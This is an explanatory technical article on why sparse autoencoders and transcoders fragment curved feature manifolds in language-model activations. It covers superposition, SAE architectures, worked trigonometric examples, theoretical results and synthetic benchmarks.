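# Why sparse autoencoders capture only fragments of the structure in language-model activations

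## What sparse autoencoders and transcoders do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a short list of active units from a very large set, then reconstructs the snapshot from the list. A transcoder is similar, but it imitates one step of the model's computation instead of copying its state. Both are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers who use them hope that each active unit stands for something a person can name, such as a city or a bug in code. Researchers have reported that many concepts inside language models lie along curves and surfaces, and that SAEs tend to split these shapes into pieces.

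### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. An activation is typically a few thousand numbers long, so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Neither part overwrites what came before. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out, each part adds its output to a running vector:

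x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier parts of the model have added, so it carries many pieces of information at once.

Individual neurons are the obvious place to look for separate concepts. Neurons are the numbers inside an MLP that a simple nonlinear function acts on separately. This makes the axes of the MLP layer special and gives some reason to expect a concept to line up with one of them. The residual stream has no such axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could scramble the coordinates of a residual stream vector with a linear transformation, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and have an identical model.

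Even MLP neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, which challenges the view that neurons are a bad starting point.

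### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a variable that the model represents. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction if the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, in which the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others. If most features are absent most of the time, overlapping features are rarely present together, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out much of the interference.

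Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

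Giving each feature "its own direction" is an assumption, and it has a name: the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest form an activation is a sum

x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each w is a fixed direction and each a is the strength of one feature. There are good reasons to expect something like it. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas a feature stored in a nonlinear way would take several. But how much of a model the hypothesis covers is disputed. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate a weak version (some concepts are directions) from a strong one (all of them are), and they judge that existing work has refuted the strong version for some models. An earlier definition also required every feature to be one-dimensional, and they count that requirement as refuted too. SAEs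 have kept it, in the sense that each unit still has exactly one direction.

There is also no settled definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* tentatively defines one as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that activations really are sums of a few directions out of a huge set. The task is then to find the set. An SAE attempts this with two matrix multiplications, written here as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write them, apart from the letter z:

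z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, takes an activation x with n numbers and produces a list z of M numbers, where M is much larger than n. Each entry of z is called a latent. For each latent, a row of W_enc scores how well the activation matches some pattern, and b_enc shifts the score. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero and keeps the rest positive. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has one column of W_dec, called its decoder direction. To compute the reconstruction x̂, the decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value, sums the results, and adds a constant vector. The set of all decoder directions is called the dictionary.

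Many papers call the latents "features". Sharkey and colleagues note that others prefer "latent" because "feature" already refers to several ideas. The distinction matters because a latent is something the SAE has learned and need not match anything the language model represents.

Training adjusts the matrices to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(z) grows as more latents become active, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. The sparsity term is needed because, with more latents than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write x as a sum of dictionary directions, and the term favors those that use few directions. Finding the sum with the fewest directions is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it is a weak method. They worried that a stronger algorithm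 might find features that the model itself cannot access, while an SAE is built much like an MLP layer and should have similar abilities.

The loss has no term for what latents mean or how they relate to one another. The method relies on sparsity to make them interpretable.

SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce that sparsity. Early SAEs used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. This is easy to train but makes active latents too weak. If an activation lies exactly a units along one decoder direction of length 1, and the latent fires at strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the shortfall is λ/2 however strong the signal is. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK SAEs to OpenAI's models. These drop the penalty, keep the k largest latents and set the rest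 to zero. JumpReLU SAEs, the subject of *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own threshold, set it to zero below that threshold and leave it unchanged above. They are trained with a penalty on the number of active latents.

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to push their earliest latents towards general concepts. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) nest several dictionaries inside one another and require each to reconstruct the input without the larger ones. On their largest test model, they enforced sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen variants of the basic SAE.

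### L0 and explained variance

Researchers usually evaluate an SAE by two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation around their average that the reconstruction reproduces.

A toy case shows how they are computed. Let activations have two dimensions, and let the SAE have four latents, whose decoder directions point right (1, 0), up (0, 1), left (−1, 0) and down (0, −1). Four tokens have these activations:

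| Activation | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | right at 3, up at 1 | (3, 1) | 0 |
| (−3, −1) | left at 3 | (−3, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 3) | up at 3 | (0, 3) | 1 |
| (−1, −3) | down at 3 | (0, −3) | 1 |

Latents fire five times across the four tokens, so L0 is 5/4 = 1.25. The average activation is (0, 0), and each token lies at a squared distance of 10 from it, for a total of 40. The squared errors add up to 3, so explained variance is 1 − 3/40, or 92.5 percent. Letting a second latent fire on every token would raise explained variance to 100 percent and L0 to 2.

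The same trade-off appears at a larger scale in real dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes measurements of two public SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on layer 6 of Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B. One had an L0 of 38.3 and left 22.6 percent of the variance unexplained. The other had about twice as many active latents, with an L0 of 76.1, and left 18.6 percent unexplained, a reduction of four percentage points.

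### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder equations as an SAE. What changes is the target. An SAE receives an activation and must return that same activation. A transcoder receives the input to an MLP and must return the MLP's output, so the loss of Dunefsky and colleagues is

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and the last term is the L1 penalty again. In effect researchers are training a wider, sparser substitute for the MLP. The encoder row of a latent describes what sets it off, and its decoder direction is what it then adds to the residual stream.

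Researchers use transcoders because an SAE describes activations but not the computation between them. With one SAE before an MLP and another after it, a researcher can only trace how an earlier latent affects a later one by going through the MLP's own neurons, and there are often too many to manage. A transcoder replaces those neurons with its own latents. It still assigns one direction to each latent, and its training still penalizes every active latent, so any problems these two constraints cause for SAEs are likely to affect transcoders too.

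A crosscoder extends this approach to several layers at once, for instance by reconstructing their activations from a single list of latents.

### A short history, 2023 to 2026

Bruno Olshausen and David Field published work on sparse dictionary learning in the 1990s, and its use on language models grew quickly after two papers appeared in the autumn of 2023. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a latent, they had a language model describe it from sample texts and then predict its activity on other texts from the description alone. The latents scored higher on average than neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost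 disappeared by the final one. In October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in their one-layer model, using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents.

It was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a commercial model until May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and errors in code. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. A month later, Gao and colleagues described a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4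 in which only 7 percent were dead.

The emphasis then moved to public releases. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provided JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) did the same for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and added transcoders. Google DeepMind, which produced both, had by then deprioritised fundamental work on tools like SAEs, according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Releases from other groups include *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers all layers of seven Qwen models with 32,000 to 128,000 latents per dictionary and an L0 of 50 or 100, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers the chat-tuned versions of Qwen3.

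### Curved features and two meanings of "capture"

A single number, the hour, determines where the tip of a clock's hour hand is, but the tip moves around a circle, which needs two dimensions. Its position along any single direction isn't enough to determine the hour. For example, the tip is equally far to the right at two o'clock and at four.

Some concepts inside language models appear to have this kind of layout. The standard example is the days of the week, which fit naturally on a ring because Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found the days arranged in a cycle in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They also found colours on a curved surface, with hue running round it. A curve or surface along which a concept varies smoothly is called a feature manifold.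 The linear representation hypothesis describes the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. Whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold is an open problem, and Bhalla and colleagues call their use of the word partly convention and partly hope.

Saying that an SAE captures a manifold can mean either that it reconstructs the activations accurately, so that points on the ring come back as points on the ring, or that its latents are organised so that someone reading them can see there is a ring. Bhalla and colleagues argue that good reconstruction shows only that the first meaning holds. An SAE that reconstructs the activations well must have preserved their geometry somewhere in its latents, so they do not treat the existence of curved features as enough to reject SAEs. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide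 SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, but would show no structure.

In the clock example, an SAE could use twelve latents, one for each hour, and reconstruct the tip's position exactly on every hour with one latent active. But the reader would find twelve separate entries among tens of thousands of others, with nothing to show that they belong together, come in an order, or form a loop. Alternatively, the SAE could use the four latents from the toy example: right, up, left and down. Anyone who plotted those four together would see the circle, but this version needs two active latents at eight of the twelve hours, where the other needs one.

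## Mathematical reasons why sparse directions split curved structure

An SAE could describe the clock hand with four latents or with twelve, and only error and sparsity determine which version training favours. For a perfect circle, both can be calculated with school trigonometry, and they favour many narrow latents over a few broad ones. Real features are messier, and several groups have proved results about what SAEs do with them, but the proofs rely on assumptions about the data, some of them very strong.

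### A circle rebuilt from fixed directions

Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has m decoder directions of length 1, spaced at equal angles δ = 360°/m. At least three directions are needed to reach the whole circle, because latents cannot be negative and two directions reach only the points in the wedge between them.

Take a point at an angle φ past one direction and δ − φ short of the next. Only one pair of strengths for those two latents reproduces the point exactly:

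z₁ = sin(δ − φ) / sin δ

z₂ = sin φ / sin δ

Adding the two and simplifying gives

z₁ + z₂ = cos(φ − δ/2) / cos(δ/2)

The sum is 1 when the point lies on a direction and rises to a maximum of 1/cos(δ/2) when the point is halfway between two directions. This maximum is 2 with three directions, where δ/2 is 60°, 1.11 with seven, and 1.009 with 24.

All three dictionaries reconstruct the circle perfectly with two latents active, but they incur different L1 penalties, because the penalty is λ times the sum of the activations. Averaged around the circle, that sum is tan(δ/2)/(δ/2), with δ in radians. It cannot fall below 1, because the activations are the lengths of steps along unit directions, and those lengths must add up to at least the distance from the origin to the circle, which is 1. Increasing the number of directions from three to 24 reduces the average penalty from 1.65λ to 1.006λ without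 improving accuracy.

Now let only one latent fire. The best choice is the nearest direction, at an angle φ from the point, with strength cos φ. The squared error is then sin²φ. Since φ ranges evenly between −π/m and π/m, the average error is

1/2 − sin(2π/m) / (4π/m)

The variance of the circle is 1, so this is also the share of variance left unexplained.

| Directions | Largest sum, two latents active | Average sum, two latents active | Variance unexplained, one latent active |
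|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 7 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 6.4% |
| 24 | 1.009 | 1.006 | 0.6% |

When the number of directions m is large, the error is close to π²/(3m²), so doubling m cuts the error to about a quarter. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents can therefore use 24 dictionary entries for the circle, lose 0.6 percent of the circle's variance, and use the second active latent for another concept.

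*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of this argument. If just two dictionary elements span a two-dimensional feature, both have to be active to rebuild it. The sparsity penalty discourages that, so the dictionary is likely to learn many elements in the same plane instead. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) saw this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* when they trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on a bare circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, each firing on a shorter arc, and levelled off only after dozens of latents.

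### What makes a feature multidimensional

One could object that a circle is just two ordinary features, one horizontal and one vertical, that happen to occur together. Engels and colleagues wrote a definition to separate the two cases. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point in d dimensions to each input in some subset, and they call the feature active on that subset. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

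- The feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that its distribution divides into two parts that do not overlap, and b is always zero in one of them.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it either separable or a mixture. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be separable. A variable for dog breeds, with one axis per breed and only one axis in use at a time, is a mixture.

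A continuous circle passes the test. Under any rotation of the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are never independent. No coordinate stays at zero along any arc of the circle, either. But the definition depends on how the points are distributed, not just on curvature. Seven isolated points on a ring, one for each day of the week, would strictly be a mixture, because a line through any two of them misses the other five. Real data rarely meets either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also defined two graded scores: the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and the largest share of active inputs that some projection places near zero.

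They used this definition to revise the superposition hypothesis. In their version, activations are sums of many sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features, each in its own subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others. This is a conjecture, though their experiments found examples that support it.

Chris Olah conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition of "linear" in *Toy Models of Superposition* had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that representations are mathematically linear. Mathematical linearity means that features combine by addition and become more intense when scaled up. Olah considered mathematical linearity the deeper claim because, if it failed, researchers would have to rethink how to read a model's weights, whereas most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions.

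A multidimensional feature can be linear in this sense, but the scaling rule restricts its shape. Each point on the manifold must extend into a ray from zero, where distance along the ray gives the feature's intensity and the ray's angle gives its meaning. A ring representing the days of the week therefore becomes a disc or a cone. Olah also suggested that if the model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be a sign that the days form one continuous feature rather than a set of separate ones.

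### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues built their theory on a similar picture, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

The sum runs over the few manifolds present in a given input. Each m is a position on one manifold, and each f places that manifold in activation space. Bhalla and colleagues use this model as a concrete case in which they can prove results, and state that they are not claiming real networks satisfy it.

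Each manifold has an intrinsic dimension, which is the number of variables needed to specify a position on it, and an embedding dimension k, which is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle and a helix both have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but k is 2 for the circle and 3 for the helix.

An SAE achieves subspace capture of a manifold M, at precision ε, if there is one fixed group S of at most k latents such that

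‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on M

where the sum runs over the latents in S and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The same few latents must work everywhere on the manifold.

If the SAE assigns more than k latents to a manifold, it no longer has to reuse the same group everywhere, and different latents can cover different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish two forms. In shattering, the sets of latents active at different places are nearly disjoint, as when 24 latents each fire on a different part of a circle. In dilution, the active sets overlap heavily, but no group of k or fewer latents accounts for the manifold. One example would be a circle with 24 directions, five of which fire at every point. In synthetic data, changing the number of latents allowed per input moved their SAEs from one regime to another.

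Their Theorem 1 gives conditions for capture. It involves a number μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. Suppose that:

1. M lies in a k-dimensional flat space.
2. Some k decoder directions span exactly that space.
3. μ < 1/(2k − 1).
4. The SAE reconstructs the points of M with an error of at most e.

Then an ideal sparse decoder using the same dictionary captures M at a precision proportional to e. The proof comes from compressed sensing, the theory of when a few measurements are enough to identify a sparse signal.

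The third condition requires μ to be below 1/3 for a circle, 1/5 for a helix, and 1/15 for a feature in eight dimensions. Any three directions in a plane include a pair whose absolute cosine is at least 1/2, so the condition allows at most two dictionary directions in the circle's plane. Every dictionary in the table above violates it. Neighbours among the 24 directions have a cosine of 0.97. The theorem in effect assumes that training has already produced a compact group with no competing directions nearby. It gives no reason to expect that outcome, and the cost calculation for the circle suggests that training will not produce it.

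Real dictionaries probably don't meet the condition as stated. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, Michaud and colleagues found between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, and a single such pair violates the condition for every k above 1. In the one dictionary where they investigated these neighbours, all of them were dead, so deleting dead latents might remove the worst pairs. The theorem also considers only one manifold, whereas an activation usually combines several.

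### The ideal decoder and the trained encoder

The "ideal sparse decoder" in Theorem 1 is a search procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit. It finds the dictionary direction that best matches the activation, subtracts the part that direction accounts for, and repeats the search on the remainder. An SAE replaces this search with a one-step encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, meaning that the encoder learns a fast rule once and applies it to every activation instead of running a new search each time. The encoder's code can be worse than the best sparse code available with the same dictionary, and this difference in quality is called the amortisation gap.

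The circle shows where the gap comes from. To rebuild it with two latents, each latent's strength must follow

z = cos φ − |sin φ| · cos δ / sin δ

where φ is the angle from that latent's own direction. Because of the term |sin φ|, this curve has a sharp corner at φ = 0. A standard encoder computes a linear score and passes it on unchanged once the latent is active, so it cannot produce a corner there. The term disappears only when δ is 90°, which means four directions. So the four-latent clock is the one evenly spaced dictionary for which a standard encoder finds the exact two-latent code. With three directions, an encoder can still rebuild the circle perfectly by keeping all three latents on almost everywhere, at a constant sum of 2.

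*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a linear step followed by a nonlinearity must leave a gap even on problems that compressed sensing can solve. That result is for general sparse codes. Dorrell (2026) notes in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that ordinary SAEs do reach the ideal solution in some settings.

Matching pursuit also differs from an SAE in that it can use a direction with a negative strength, so two directions at right angles are enough for a whole circle. SAE latents can't be negative, so an SAE with two latents would first have to shift the circle with its constant vector. If that vector is (−1, −1), the latents can fire at 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative. Their sum averages 2, against 1.27 for the four-latent version. Both latents would also have to fire at 1 on every token where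 the concept is absent, to cancel the constant vector. Capturing a usually absent feature with exactly k latents therefore incurs a high sparsity penalty.

Bhalla and colleagues also describe an "impossibility claim for current SAE architectures" in their introduction, but the only impossibility result they prove is an appendix lemma about a different kind of SAE. In that kind, dictionary entries are points called landmarks, and a reconstruction is a weighted average of them. If two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces and both are always present, each landmark has to be within a small distance ε of some combined position m₁ + m₂, so it cannot be near either manifold alone. With two circles of radius 1, every landmark is at least 1 − ε away from both. Covering each circle at 24 positions would take 24 × 24 = 576 landmarks, whereas an ordinary SAE would need 48 directions.

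Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma does not apply to ordinary SAEs, because these add directions with independent strengths. The lemma also requires the second manifold to stay away from zero, which excludes concepts that are sometimes absent. The paper does not prove that an ordinary SAE cannot represent a curved feature compactly.

### The regions an encoder can mark out

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies how the encoder contributes to this problem. A latent's receptive field is the set of activations on which it fires. The latent can represent a single concept only if its receptive field matches the region that the concept occupies, so using a particular encoder amounts to assuming that concepts occupy regions of the shapes it can produce.

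A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a linear score passes a threshold. Its receptive field is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, and it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent fires when its score is among the k largest, so its receptive field is a pyramid-shaped region fanning out from the centre. This lets TopK isolate concepts that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of latents on every input, which is appropriate only if every concept has the same dimension.

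Hindupur and colleagues checked both predictions on synthetic clusters. The first test used two-dimensional clusters, some closer to the centre than others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a linearly separable cluster with an F1 score of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. (F1 combines how often a detector is right when it fires with how many true cases it finds.) The second test used five clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active latents to each cluster. They did not test BatchTopK, which lets that number vary between tokens.

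The mathematics correctly describes the shape of receptive fields, but how well it applies to language models depends on how those models represent concepts, which Hindupur and colleagues say is not yet fully understood. They cite the circular representation of the days of the week as evidence that concepts differ in dimension. Their analysis also focuses on mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence can be French, angry and about football at once.

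### Curved features in a growing dictionary

If a common curved feature can always use another latent, a larger dictionary may go on subdividing it and never reach rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues turned this worry into an allocation problem. Feature i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ of the N latents. The total loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on feature i. Splitting the loss like this requires every latent to serve one feature only and all features to occupy perpendicular subspaces. They accept that real SAEs break both rules.

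For features that are simply on or off, one latent each is enough, and the SAE learns the N most common. For curved features they assume that the loss falls gradually, as n^(−β), and that frequencies fall with rank as i^(−(1+α)). At the optimum an extra latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, which gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If α is less than β, the number of features an SAE discovers grows in proportion to its dictionary size N. If β is less than α, then γ exceeds 1, and the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes. The number of features discovered then grows only as N^(1/γ). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary ten times larger yields five times as many features. A single curved feature can cause much of this shortfall. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold and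 all others were on or off, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs are in this regime is unresolved, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence on α is weak. In a few Gemma Scope SAEs, the firing rates of latents fall with rank at slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the model does not allow. Another estimate, from the rate at which language models improve with size, gives 0.07 to 0.34. For β, they trained SAEs on hollow spheres and measured about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. This is below all of their positive estimates of α, which puts it in the bad regime.

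The result changed when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2 units. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs then stopped benefiting from additional latents at roughly 2d latents for a d-dimensional feature, which is one for each direction along each axis, as in the four-latent clock. Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument against the worry. Olah's scaling rule also predicts a varying radius, since a feature that can be more or less intense has points all along its rays.

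A likely explanation is that each latent's receptive field is a half-space. For a latent to fire only within 30° of its direction on a circle of radius 1, its threshold must be cos 30°, or 0.87. The same latent fires out to 64° at radius 2 and never fires at radius 0.5, so latents can divide the circle into narrow tiles only when the radius is fixed.

So tiling would still help, but the encoder cannot achieve the benefit. In the ideal problem, using 24 directions lowers the L1 penalty by the same proportion at every radius. Dorrell proves more generally that, in ideal dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, the optimal solution divides the data into finer categories as the dictionary widens, until each ray of data has its own latent. The proof makes no assumptions about how the data arose, but it requires about N²/2 latents for N data points and does not account for the encoder's limits.

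If this explanation is right, TopK SAEs should be more prone to tiling, because their regions are defined largely by angle and variation in radius would disturb them less. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on these shapes. Their survey of decoder directions doesn't settle the matter either. If thousands of latents crowded onto one low-dimensional manifold, many would have almost identical neighbours. Few Gemma Scope latents had such neighbours, while a meaningful fraction of latents for the image model Inception-v1 did, though these could be duplicates. Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, which the 2d solution would not predict.

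### Recovery of one-dimensional features

SAEs can also lose features that are straight. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Cui, Zhang and colleagues derived a formula for an SAE's optimal weights and concluded that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

Cui and colleagues' model takes n independent one-dimensional features, each absent with probability S, and compresses them into fewer dimensions with a matrix W. The SAE has no bias terms and no sparsity penalty, and its encoder is the transpose of its decoder. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that earlier theory was limited to such tied weights. Cui and colleagues also assume that overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the small networks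 of Elhage and colleagues. They argue that the best encoder under these conditions is the transpose of W.

Under that formula, feature strengths can shrink or vanish. If two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, only their difference reaches the SAE, which outputs 0.2 and 0. If three features with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 point 120° apart, like the directions in the first dictionary for the circle, the SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0.

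In both examples, much of the loss happens before the activation reaches the SAE. Three directions 120° apart add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. No method could determine from the activation alone which strengths produced it. The encoder is still responsible for part of the failure, because a better sparse coding method would have found 0.4 and 0.2.

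The formula is wrong for the triangle. If two of the three features are present at strength 1, the activation has length 1 and lies halfway between their directions. The two corresponding latents each have value 0.5, and the reconstruction has length 0.5. Multiplying all the weights by a number c slightly above 1 lengthens every reconstruction by a factor of c², which reduces the error for this activation by an amount proportional to c² − 1. The error grows for activations that trigger only one latent, but only in proportion to (c² − 1)², which is much smaller. The total loss falls, so the transpose of W does not minimize it. The published proof shows only that the errors average to zero. The formula does hold for opposite pairs, because their reconstruction is exact.

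Their positive result is better supported. As S approaches 1, inputs almost never contain two features at once, and the transpose of W then recovers each feature exactly, provided that no two feature directions have a positive cosine. Real activations, however, typically combine many features, and these features are not independent, since a token about Tuesday is usually not also about Wednesday. Assuming independence also excludes every irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues, because the coordinates of such a feature depend on one another by definition.

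The condition on cosines is just as restrictive, because a space of n dimensions can hold at most 2n directions whose cosines with one another are all zero or negative. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the result could cover at most 8,192 features. The smallest dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues trained on that model have 32,768 latents. Cui and colleagues remark that TopK and JumpReLU encoders can tolerate some positive overlap. In their synthetic test, they packed 200 features into 20 dimensions, five times as many as the condition allows.

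## Experiments where the true features are known

Every proof about SAEs assumes something about how features are arranged in activation space, but nobody knows how they are arranged in a real language model. Researchers can instead create synthetic activations by adding together features they choose, then train an SAE on the sums and check whether its latents match those features.

### A benchmark of curved shapes

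Bhalla and colleagues built a test of this kind for manifolds. It uses eight kinds of shape: line segments, circles, flat discs, spheres, helices, Möbius strips, tori (doughnut surfaces) and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral). There are six versions of each, and each of the 48 resulting shapes lies in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. An artificial activation is the sum of four points, one from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise.

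They centred every shape on zero and scaled them all to the same average size. Otherwise the large Swiss rolls would have dominated the error, and the SAE could have kept its error low without reconstructing the smallest circles. Scaling gave the six circles the same radius, so they differed only in orientation. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million activations, at nine values of k between 3 and 25.

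To test whether one small, fixed group of latents captures a given circle, Bhalla and colleagues:

1. run the SAE on all the test activations that include this circle;
2. pick the decoder direction that explains most of the variance in the circle's true contribution, subtract what it explains, and repeat until they have n directions;
3. set every other latent to zero and decode what remains;
4. compare the result with the circle's true contribution.

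The score, called restricted R², is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the true contribution. If n is no larger than the shape's embedding dimension (2 for a circle, 3 for a sphere), a score near 1 indicates that the chosen latents capture the shape. These latents keep the values they had on the full mixture of four shapes, so the encoder as well as the dictionary can cause a poor score.

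This standard is harsher than it looks, because the latents cannot be negative and the shapes are centred on zero. A line segment has an embedding dimension of 1, but a single latent can rebuild only the half on one side of zero, so its score cannot exceed 0.5. For a circle, two latents score below 0.75. One extra latent removes the limit in both cases. Bhalla and colleagues also computed scores with up to two more latents than the embedding dimension, which are the fairer test.

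Capture peaked when about four latents were active per activation. Bhalla and colleagues' theory explains a peak in general by the need for the sparsity level to suit the dimension of the shape. The number of shapes per activation, also four, probably matters too. With three active latents and four shapes, some latent has to represent more than one shape or some shape gets no latent. Bhalla and colleagues found that below the peak, latents are broadly shared and each shape is shattered across unrelated groups. Above the peak, the SAE has more latents than it needs and uses them redundantly, which produces dilution.

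Four active latents can't fully capture four shapes, though, because the eight kinds of shape have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so four of them together have 10.5 coordinates on average. The peak marks only the best of the settings they tried. Another result suggests a higher k. They fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to fire together and which exclude one another, then looked for groups. The groups matched the true shapes most cleanly when k was between about 8 and 16, a range that includes 10.5.

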